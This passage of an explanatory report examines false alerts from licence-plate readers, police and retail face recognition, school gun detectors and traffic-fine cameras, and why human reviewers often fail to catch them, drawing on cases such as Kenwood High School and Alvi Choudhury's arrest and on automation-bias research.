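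Of the 328 alerts, 233 (71%) are wrong, even though 99.998% of the cars that nobody is looking for pass without an alert. The share of wanted cars that the system catches has little effect on that 71%. If it caught 75% of them instead of 95%, 76% of the alerts would be wrong.

A plate reader can have a false hit rate of one in 43,000 without reading plates particularly well. If it misreads 7% of plates, as Flock's figure of 93 correct reads in 100 implies, that rate means about one misread in 3,000 matches a listed number. We would expect this if one valid plate number in 3,000 were on the hotlist and each misread produced a valid number at random.

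But we can't work out the false hit rate from the 71% alone. Red Banyan works through a similar example in which one car in 1,000 is wanted and one in 400 of the others causes a false hit. That also makes 71% of the alerts wrong, but the false hit rate is about a hundred times higher than one in 43,000. To choose between the examples, we'd need to know how many plates Roseville's cameras read in those two years. The lower rate would imply about 43 million passing cars, or 60,000 a day, which is possible for a city's network of cameras.

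The risk of a false alert also varies widely between drivers, which an average rate doesn't show. The man whose 9 was repeatedly misread as an 8 had a plate one character away from a listed one, so he risked a false alert every time he passed a camera with a poor view. Most other drivers in Roseville could pass the same camera for years without causing one, because no likely misreading of their plates is on the list.

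### The test cars that matched a lost plate

On 28 June 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a shop in Plymouth, Minnesota. The driver was Joel Feder, a motoring journalist who had borrowed the car from Jaguar Land Rover to review. Feder writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that officers with their hands on their guns shouted at him and his wife to get out, and said the car's plates were stolen. Flock's cameras had been alerting them to the car for days.

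The Range Rover had a New Jersey manufacturer's plate, 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in smaller characters. The missing plate, 34 03 DTM, came from another of the company's cars and disappeared during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. According to Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026), the loss was recorded as 34 DTM, without the small digits. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* reports that California authorities had also listed the plate as stolen, not just lost.

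Feder believed that the software had overlooked the small 10. A Flock spokesman, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, said instead that the software had looked for 34 DTM and found it, and would have raised the alert even if the 10 had been full size. Police often start with only part of a plate, so Flock had set up the matching to report plates that contain the listed characters. Officers are supposed to notice any extra characters.

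The original fault was therefore in the list, and the matching rule made it worse. An entry meant for one lost plate matched up to 100 plates, from 34 00 DTM to 34 99 DTM. An officer told Feder that police were tracking four other cars whose plates fit this pattern in Minnesota that week. It is unclear whether the camera read the small digits, but by Flock's account, a camera that did would have raised the same alert.

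The rule makes sense when a witness remembers half a plate. It is dangerous when someone enters a complete plate incorrectly, because the software treats the mistake as a deliberately broad search. Requiring users to mark partial entries would distinguish the two cases and warn the officer that the alert might concern one of many cars. In Plymouth, the photograph on the officer's phone clearly showed 34 10 DTM.

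The same happened to a writer for another motoring site, who described the experience in Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026). He was also driving a Range Rover on loan from the manufacturer and had the insurance and ownership papers with him. But the officer had no vehicle identification number he could verify electronically, so the stop took longer.

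Outdated entries cause the same kind of error on ordinary plates. 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled over innocent people* reports that Los Angeles officers confirmed 161 plate matches in two months and then found that the cars weren't stolen. Even an up-to-date list can produce a wrong match if two vehicles share a number. Red Banyan cites a television investigation which found that Rhode Island and Massachusetts issue the same number on different types of plate, such as car and trailer plates, and that drivers had received toll bills for trips they hadn't made. The Institute for Justice (2026), a US legal advocacy group, counts at least 27 wrongful stops since 2018 after plate reader errors.

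### Five false matches from a rate of one in 100 million

A face has no characters to misread. Instead, a false match occurs when the faces of two different people are similar enough to pass the threshold. The system compares every passer-by with every face on the watchlist, so even a very small chance of error per comparison adds up. The expected number of false matches is

$$\text{false matches} = f \times L \times n,$$

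where $f$ is the false match rate per comparison, $L$ the number of faces on the list and $n$ the number of people scanned. With a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, a list of 10,000 faces and 50,000 passers-by,

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} \times 10{,}000 \times 50{,}000 = 5.$$

If a face recognition system produces five false matches and also correctly recognises three people on the list, five of its eight alerts are wrong. Doubling the list doubles the false matches but adds true ones only if the extra people walk past the camera. This calculation uses one average false-match rate for all comparisons, although the system is more likely to confuse relatives, or people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

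London's live system does far better than the example. Its ten false alerts in about three million faces work out to roughly one false match per 5 billion comparisons, if the watchlist held about 17,000 people throughout.

A force can achieve a rate that low partly by setting a high threshold, which makes the system miss more wanted people. Essex Police asked University of Cambridge researchers to measure this, and 188 actors walked past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist and very rarely raised a false alert. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than others. These results can't be applied directly to London, where the force may use a different setup.

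### A search that always finds somebody

Unlike a live camera, a retrospective search without a threshold returns candidates even when the right person isn't on file. It also compares each face with many more photographs. Eastern Eye reports that British police run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. With a threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, each search would produce 0.19 false matches on average, or about 4,750 a month across all searches.

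A false match rate of one in 100 million comparisons is realistic for this software at a fairly strict setting. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 produced 2 false results per 1,000 searches. Each search covered about 180,000 images, so the rate was about one false match per 90 million comparisons. The national police database is a hundred times larger, so the same rate would give about 200 false results per 1,000 searches. This is a rough extrapolation, since the laboratory balanced its reference set by sex and ethnicity and the police database is not balanced.

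The police may use a looser setting. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person is on file. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the same extrapolation gives about three wrong faces per search.

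Many investigators would rather have a long list of potential suspects than an empty one. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. That preference is understandable for a detective with no other leads, who may treat each candidate as only a suggestion. But the people on the list suffer if somebody later treats the suggestion as evidence.

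### Whose faces the software confuses

Some people are more likely than others to be falsely matched. The National Physical Laboratory tested the police software, made by the German company Cognitec, and broke down the results by sex and ethnicity. It reported misses at a threshold of 0.90 and false results at 0.80.

| Group | Misses per 1,000 searches at 0.90 | False results per 1,000 searches at 0.80 |
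|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 31 | 30 |
| Asian men | 10 | 53 |
| Black women | 99 | 99 |
| Black men | 170 | 4 |
| White women | 79 | 1 |
| White men | 95 | 0 |

False results varied far more between groups than misses did. The software returned a wrong face in about one in ten searches for Black women and in none for White men. Black men had few false results but the most misses, although the difference in misses between them and Black women could be due to chance. The test included only 60 Black women and 51 Black men, so the exact rates are uncertain.

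The rate of false results also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 52 per 1,000 searches for people aged 21 to 29 and one per 1,000 for people aged 42 and over.

A single threshold can produce such differences because the software may give photographs of two different Black women, for instance, a higher similarity score than photographs of two different White men. The laboratory did not determine why. Too few training photographs from a group can cause this, but the result alone doesn't prove that they did.

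Who the police search for also affects who turns up as a wrong candidate. The laboratory recalculated its results as if police searched for the same mix of people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of wrong top candidates dropped from 37% to 9%, and White men's share rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory notes that the choice of searches can have a larger effect than bias in the software. That is true of the overall mix, but Black women still made up 9% of wrong top candidates while accounting for only about 1% of the arrests in the data.

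Idemia's software, which is due to replace Cognitec's, did much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs and found a range of thresholds with no errors of either kind, and so no differences between groups. Differences appeared when the laboratory moved the threshold outside that range. At a setting that missed 5% of people overall, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 2.6% of Asian people. At a setting that gave false results in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for people aged 42 and over.

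All the photographs in both tests were fairly good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. With no threshold, Cognitec's software ranked the right face first in all 283 searches with custody-style photographs, in 1,133 of 1,135 with photographs from the type of phone an officer would use, and in 1,014 of 1,015 with selfies. With photographs this good, accuracy barely differed between image types, so the results don't show the error rate for a grainy still from a shop camera.

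The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public comparison of face search software, which vendors often cite. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the maker of the replacement software, announced that its algorithm achieved top performance in NIST's latest test. Beating competitors on NIST's images is good evidence of quality, but a police force needs to know the error rate on its own images, with its own threshold and list.

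A police force also needs test results for the software version it runs. British police were using a version of Cognitec's software from 2020, which the company has since updated several times, with improvements in NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A vendor's current ranking, even if accurate, may therefore not apply to the version a detective is using.

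### An arrest in Southampton

On 8 January 2026, two police officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. They took him away in handcuffs.

Choudhury had never been to Milton Keynes and had been working at the time of the burglary. But Hampshire Constabulary had arrested him for a Thames Valley Police case, and he spent about ten hours in custody waiting for Thames Valley officers to question him, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. They released him at two in the morning.

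Thames Valley Police searched the national database with footage of a man suspected of a £3,000 burglary, and the software matched him with a man named Choudhury. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury thought the suspect looked ten years younger than him. Both men were of South Asian heritage.

Slavin writes for the news site LADbible that police had his photograph on file because they had arrested him in 2021, after someone assaulted him on a night out in Portsmouth. He says that arrest was a mistake too. Without it, a search of the database could not have returned his face, however much he resembled the burglar.

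Thames Valley Police said that officers' own visual assessment was also a deciding factor in the arrest, according to People of Color in Tech (2026). This reasonably corrects headlines that blamed the software alone, but it is a weak defence. The software had already selected Choudhury from millions of photographs because he resembled the man in the footage. An officer who then agrees that the two look alike mostly confirms that the search worked and adds little evidence that they are the same person. Independent evidence, such as where Choudhury was that day, would have been far more informative.

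The bias that the laboratory measured could plausibly have contributed to the arrest, but the laboratory's rates don't prove that it was decisive. At a threshold of 0.80, Asian men had 53 false results per 1,000 searches and White men had none, so the software was more likely to return a wrong face for a suspect like this one. Without a threshold, though, a search returns wrong faces for anyone who isn't on file, including a White suspect.

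After the laboratory's results came out, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence that the software had harmed anyone in an individual case, and that this was "more by luck than design". Gould (2026), Choudhury's solicitor, argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that such harm has now occurred. Choudhury is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

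A case that became widely known in 2026 had a much worse outcome. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank frauds by a woman with a false military identity card, and face recognition linked the surveillance footage to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. They obtained a warrant, and she was arrested in July 2025. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that Lipps spent more than five months in jail. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota.

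Fargo's police first said they had used the right safeguards. In March 2026, the police chief apologised after learning that the match came from a neighbouring department's software, not the state database, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The chief had evidently not known which system produced the match, so he could hardly have known its error rate. The civil liberties group ACLU of Georgia lists Lipps in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* among the people US police have wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition.

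### A customer at Sainsbury's

On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, was at a Sainsbury's supermarket in East Dulwich, south London. He had scanned his drinks, snacks and loyalty card and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Two managers told him they would not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week, and made him leave without his shopping. Near the exit, he saw his own face ringed in red on an overhead screen.

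The store's live system came from Facewatch, a company that compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist of people whom shops have reported. Both Facewatch and Sainsbury's rejected the first headlines, which blamed the software. Facewatch told Asian Trader that its technology was "not at fault", and Sainsbury's attributed the incident to "human error" (*Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*). Facewatch said that the system had correctly identified someone else and that staff had then approached the wrong man, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*.

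Staff could have confused one customer with another, because an alert can stay on their devices for up to an hour. The red ring is harder to interpret, since it might have marked a match or any face that the camera found. Seeing the alert itself would settle the question, but the public account of it comes from the companies that supplied and used the system.

Sainsbury's apologised, sent Arnold £150 in vouchers and switched the system off in that store. It turned the cameras back on some weeks later, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sainsbury's facial recognition returns to store that wrongly ejected innocent shopper*. The company had also blamed staff when a store in Elephant and Castle ejected another customer, Warren Rajah, who was not on Facewatch's database.

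Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that this figure covers two algorithms and a human check, but nothing that happens after the alert reaches the shop. The network sent 297,433 alerts between January and June 2026. If 0.02% of those were wrong, there were about 59 false alerts in six months. If the 0.02% applies to all faces scanned, there were 200 errors for every million shoppers. Facewatch rejects both readings and says further checks remove the remaining 0.02% before an alert goes out, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*. By the companies' own account, staff picked out Arnold and Rajah by mistake after the alerts had arrived, so neither error would count against the 99.98%.

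## When do human checkers stop an error, and when do they not?

Most buyers of image recognition rely on people to catch the software's mistakes before they harm anyone. At Sainsbury's, according to the companies, the alerts were correct and staff made mistakes in acting on them. At Kenwood High School, people caught the software's mistake within two minutes, but armed police still came.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

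Baltimore County Public Schools published a timeline eight days after the incident of 20 October 2025. Four students filed a lawsuit on 17 November 2026 that adds detail, and IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises it. No court has ruled on the students' allegations.

| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Taki Allen, 16, and three friends wait for a ride home after football practice | Complaint |
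| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags the bag in Allen's hand with a confidence score of 90%, and Omnilert's monitoring staff approve the image | Complaint |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out for review | School district |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it | School district |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | School district |
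| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | School district |

People made three separate decisions about this image. Omnilert's staff approved it. A company spokesperson said in CBS News Baltimore's *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* that it closely resembled a gun and that the company verified and forwarded it "within seconds". The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a county police sergeant then looked at it and, according to the complaint, recognised a bag of chips. More than ten minutes later, the principal opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer.

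At least six police cars came. According to the complaint, as described by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer commented, "It's the Omnilert." He evidently knew of the system, but the officers had not seen the cancellation.

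The principal hadn't seen the texted cancellation either, according to the state's inspector general for education, whose findings The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal had followed the link in the alert, watched the video and paused to enlarge the image, and the inspector general found that a person doing this on a phone could overlook the text. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

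The students' lawyer describes the same events differently in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. He says the principal "overrides the cancellation", which implies that she knew about it. That difference could matter a great deal in court, but either version points to the same weakness. Omnilert's statement on the lawsuit says that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled", but at Kenwood the link still opened the video long after the cancellation, and anyone could forward a picture from it with nothing to show that three officials had dismissed the alert.

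Haste doesn't explain this failure. The principal made the report 11 minutes after the cancellation, and police sent officers four minutes later. If a student had been holding a gun, a report 13 minutes after the alert might well have come too late.

### A bag, a hand or a finger

Omnilert attributed the false alarm to the lighting, while the inspector general attributed it to the student's hand. Investigators described an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers, near the hip or pocket, and rejected the idea that the software had mistaken a blue chip bag for a gun. In Hindustan Times' *AI flagged Doritos bag as gun, police handcuff four Maryland teens*, the student, Allen, described "two hands and one finger out".

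These accounts are compatible, since a finger pointing along the edge of a shiny bag could look like a barrel, especially in poor light. But the accounts suggest different fixes, because better lighting would do little to correct a detector that reacts to how people hold things.

Omnilert also maintained that the image looks like a gun to most people even after they know it isn't one, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI zamijenio čips za pištolj, teško naoružana policija okružila učenika*, a Croatian report based on American coverage. Allen disagreed when police showed him the picture, and the three officials apparently recognized a bag in less than two minutes. The company may still be right about how the image looks at first glance. Researchers could test this by showing it to people who don't know the story, mixed in with pictures of real guns and other harmless objects.

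### Bias, training and fifteen recipients

The inspector general investigated complaints that the software targeted students of colour and found no bias, reasoning that the software looks for moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. That rules out deliberate use of race, but it doesn't show that false alarms are equally common for everyone. A face matcher doesn't need a person's ethnicity as an input either, yet the National Physical Laboratory measured large differences between groups. The equivalent evidence for a gun detector would be false alarm rates for Black and White students in similar situations.

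Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, does not accept the finding. He told WMAR-2 News that a white woman walking her dog past the school would not have set off an alert, but a Black person doing the same would. He also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Examining the software can't answer that question, because it is about what a person decided after the software had finished.

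Investigators heard that principals and other administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but the district had no attendance logs to prove it. They also found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had trained nobody individually.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the schools and ten from the county police. Only a few of them were supposed to decide anything, and the district sent the alert to the others to keep them informed. This is reasonable if a real gunman is in the building, since a principal would want to know at once, but each extra recipient can restart the response after the reviewers have stopped it. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app rather than text messages, and that executive staff and police train twice a year. The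 district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November.

Training is probably the weakest of these measures. It reminds principals to call the safety office first, but the Kenwood principal did try to reach safety staff. Replacing the picture with the word "cancelled" would work even if the principal had forgotten the training.

### Another search, and a clarinet

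On 7 November 2025 (AI Incident Database, *Parkville High School*), less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same county. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff relocated students while officers searched the building and found no weapon. Under the district's procedure, police respond only after its reviewers have validated an alert, so either the reviewers passed a false alarm at Parkville or somebody bypassed them again. The published accounts don't show which happened, and the two failures would need different remedies.

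On 9 December 2025, a camera at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, filmed a student carrying a clarinet, and the school's ZeroEyes gun detector flagged the image. ZeroEyes staff look at every flagged image before the company alerts anyone. The staff approved the alert, the school went into lockdown, and police rushed to the building.

The student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day and holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the police report that WKMG News 6 obtained (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025). An officer searched classrooms and found no gunman. Dispatchers then told him that the suspected rifle might be a band instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). He found the student hiding with others in the band room.

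The superintendent said the safety system had worked as intended. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, also denied that anyone had made a mistake. He argued that the student seemed to be aiming at a door and looked very much like a gunman about to do harm, and that it was better to send the police than not to, according to *Φλόριντα* on the Greek news site Dnews, which cites The Washington Post.

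Alaimo's argument is reasonable for a reviewer who has one picture and a few seconds, because a person dressed as a soldier and aiming something down a school corridor is alarming. But if a reviewer is right to approve an alert for any object that looks like a gun, the review can hardly be judged a failure, and it protects students less than a phrase like "human-verified" suggests. Closer inspection of the same image was enough to raise the possibility that the object was an instrument.

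It is not known how often ZeroEyes staff confirm false alarms as guns. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company has released little data on its accuracy. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, real and fake (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). To judge the reviewers, we would also need to know how many harmless objects they confirmed as guns and how many guns they dismissed.

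### Tickets for legally parked cars

Reviewers of traffic fines have an easier job than school safety staff because nobody is in danger while they look, but in New York they still let through many errors. The city's buses carry Hayden AI cameras that record cars blocking bus lanes. On two routes, the M79 and the Bx35, the system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, including more than 870 that were legally parked, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. One driver, George Han, received about ten tickets, three of them on one day.

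The city's transport department says a person reviews every automated ticket. It would not explain how reviewers missed these errors or say how many reviewers it has. Together, the city's traffic cameras issue more than 40,000 tickets a day. If each review took 30 seconds, reviewing them all would take about 330 hours a day, or more than 40 full-time shifts. With far fewer staff, reviewers could do little more than glance at each ticket.

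In *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (Rose, 2025), Hayden AI said that the problem "had nothing to do with the AI" and was one of configuration. This is a fair description of the recognition step, since the cameras had apparently identified the cars and their locations correctly. But nobody had programmed the system to allow for the legal parking zones that interrupt the bus lane on the M79 route, or to send warnings rather than fines during the routes' first 60 days (a period meant to expose such faults). The result could therefore be wrong even when the recogniser read the image correctly, as with the hotlist entry that matched Joel Feder's Range Rover.

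Reviewers also needed different information to catch each fault. The roughly 2,900 tickets from the warning period could have shown cars that really were blocking the lane. The video could not show that fines had not yet started on that route, so a reviewer would have needed a list of routes and dates. For at least some of the tickets for legal parking, the image was enough to reveal the error. Another driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the photograph on his ticket showed his car outside the bus lane. A reviewer could have caught that by checking whether the car was parked illegally, but not by checking only whether the camera had found a parked car.

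The transit agency cancelled the tickets and refunded payments. Han had tried to contest his ticket in court without much success, and the apologies came after a television station covered the story.

### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

In Queensland, human reviewers remove most of the false alarms raised by software that checks traffic camera images for drivers holding phones and people not wearing seatbelts properly. *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (Queensland Audit Office, 2025) gives the numbers for 2024.

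| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Automated assessments | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by the camera company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

The percentages are calculated from the rounded figures. One car can account for several assessments, so the figures don't show how many drivers were involved. Even so, the software's first selection was mostly wrong, or at least not good enough for a fine, and only about 4% of the assessments that went to human review ended in one. If the state had fined people on the software's output alone, it would have issued about 2.6 million unjustified fines in a year.

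The auditor says the company chose to send many cases to its reviewers so that people could check more of the output while the software improves. Two people at the revenue office then look at each remaining case. They dropped about 23,000 of the cases that the company's reviewers had passed, roughly one in six. Some may have failed for legal reasons, such as an exemption, and others because the picture was unclear. The company's human review alone would have let them all through.

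The auditor did not measure how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. If 1% were, about 1,100 drivers would have received an unjustified fine. The auditor found that the transport department had sensible controls, including weekly audits that compare the software's results with human assessments, but that the department still had to assess whether those controls were complete and effective. The department had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment either. The auditor listed an inadequate "human in the loop" among the risks to consider, but did not find that the human review was inadequate.

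The auditor in another Australian state, Victoria, was more positive about the review itself. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) that the process for verifying images and issuing fines was working as intended. When the software flags a potential offence, staff at the contractor, Jenoptik, review it in several stages before police decide whether to issue a fine. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that police issued 188,493 fines between July 2023 and September 2025.

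The auditor was less satisfied with the evidence about Jenoptik's performance. The contract has 21 performance indicators, including how accurately Jenoptik finds potential offences. For some of them, the state's justice department relied on Jenoptik's own data without verifying it. Checking the accuracy independently also conflicts with privacy law. The contractor must delete an image within 24 hours if the software rejects it and within 30 days if a later reviewer does, unless the image is needed for monitoring, in which case the limit is six months. In 2025, the department broke these limits while assessing the software's accuracy. The limits protect innocent drivers, but they leave an agency little time to recheck its reviewers' decisions.

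A Dutch case shows how a wrong fine can get through such a review. A driver, Tim Hansen, reportedly received a €380 fine for using a phone at the wheel, although he says he was scratching his head with an empty hand. Dutch police also have a person check the photograph before sending a fine. But a bent arm with a hand near the ear looks much the same with or without a phone, and a single photograph doesn't show the scratching motion.

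### Why a second look can repeat the first mistake

The software removes the harmless images that are easy to recognize, so the human reviewer sees those that look most like a gun or a phone. The software and the reviewer are therefore likely to make mistakes on the same images. If their mistakes were independent, and each wrongly flagged one harmless image in 100, both would wrongly flag only one in 10,000.

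The hypothetical gun detector from the first section produced nine correct alerts and 100 false ones. If a reviewer confirms all nine correct alerts and also passes 5% of the false ones, police get 14 alerts, and 64% of them are right. If the reviewer instead passes 20% of the false ones, police get 29 alerts, and only 31% are right. The outcome depends on the reviewer's error rate on images that fooled the software, and a trial on ordinary school footage would reveal little about that rate.

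Faces are a well-studied example. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn, Schmid and Kemp (2015) gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud, and asked them to find the person in a given photograph. Participants made errors in more than half of the trials with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, so practice alone had evidently not helped. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The task is unusually hard because the software selects the most similar faces from millions. The officers who compared Alvi Choudhury with the Milton Keynes burglar faced the same difficulty.

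An alert also suggests to the checker what the image shows. The screens at the ZeroEyes operations centre stay blank until the software has identified a possible gun, so its staff never see an image without that suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly a suggestion can influence a checker. They asked 27 radiologists to put breast X-rays into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 cases, the researchers deliberately made 12 suggestions wrong.

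| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct but helped a good deal when it was wrong. Even the very experienced readers, though, misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. These percentages shouldn't be applied to school cameras, because some of the cases may have been harder than others, and choosing between neighbouring categories of suspicion is a finer judgement than telling a gun from a bag.

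People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. The doctors worked through six cases with access to advice from a language model. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for doctors who had received only correct advice. The cases were text, not images, and the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

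The design of the reviewer's task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. A screen for processing fines that requires one click to approve a fine and a written reason to reject it would probably encourage approval in the same way. Participants in the study who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably.

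Checkers who work quickly have less time to reconsider. ZeroEyes says in a press release, *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* (2026), that its experts can send a checked alert as little as three to five seconds after detection. That is enough time to recognise an obvious umbrella, but very little to replay the video or consider contextual clues, such as sheet music carried by the supposed gunman.

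When targets are rare, reviewers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The students' lawyer says Baltimore County has 12 false gun alerts a day. If that is right, each of the 176 schools gets one about every two weeks, while the central safety office sees thousands a year and almost never a gun. Three officials who cancel one false alert after another get used to cancelling. Airport security addresses this problem by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, which makes targets less rare and shows whether screeners still catch them.

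Sending an alert to more people doesn't always add more checks. Ten police employees received the Kenwood alert, and the students' lawyer asks why none of them told the responding officers what it showed. A likely reason is that each assumed the district was handling it. The lawsuit says the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

### Checks that worked, and the time they took

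The checks that stopped errors usually gave the reviewer something the software didn't have. In Roseville, officers had to get close enough to read the physical plate before stopping a car, which added little time, and the city says no misread led to a stop. Queensland added reviewers from a different organisation, and there was time for their review because a fine that arrives a week later does no harm. At Kenwood, the three officials had the authority to cancel and used it in about two minutes.

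Asking people to commit to their own answer first can also help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants that tested several ways of slowing people down, including making them decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. With these methods, participants followed wrong recommendations less often than when the AI only explained its recommendation. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which might make such designs hard to sell. A person reviewing gun alerts could similarly describe the object in the student's hand before seeing the label "gun".

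A two-minute delay is serious if the gun is real. Undark reports that the attacker in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots within 17 seconds. Even an instant alert could not have brought police from outside in that time, though it might have let some classrooms lock their doors. A school can therefore have good reason to warn the building after a five-second check, but much less reason to let that check decide how officers approach a student.

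A longer review need not delay the police, because it can continue while they drive. In Oviedo, a closer look at the image gave the right answer, but only after the officer had begun searching classrooms. At Kenwood, the first officer took about two minutes to arrive, as long as the district's whole review had taken. By then, 17 minutes had passed since the cancellation, and nobody had told him about it.

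## What have crash investigations shown about cars that misread the road?

A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second, so nobody can check what its software has recognised before the car acts. But self-driving cars record what their sensors detected and how the software responded, and investigators can publish those records after a serious crash. The records can show at which step a failure occurred, which is rarely possible for failures involving school cameras or police stops.

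### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software, a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

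The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal for its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored all its earlier positions.

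| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
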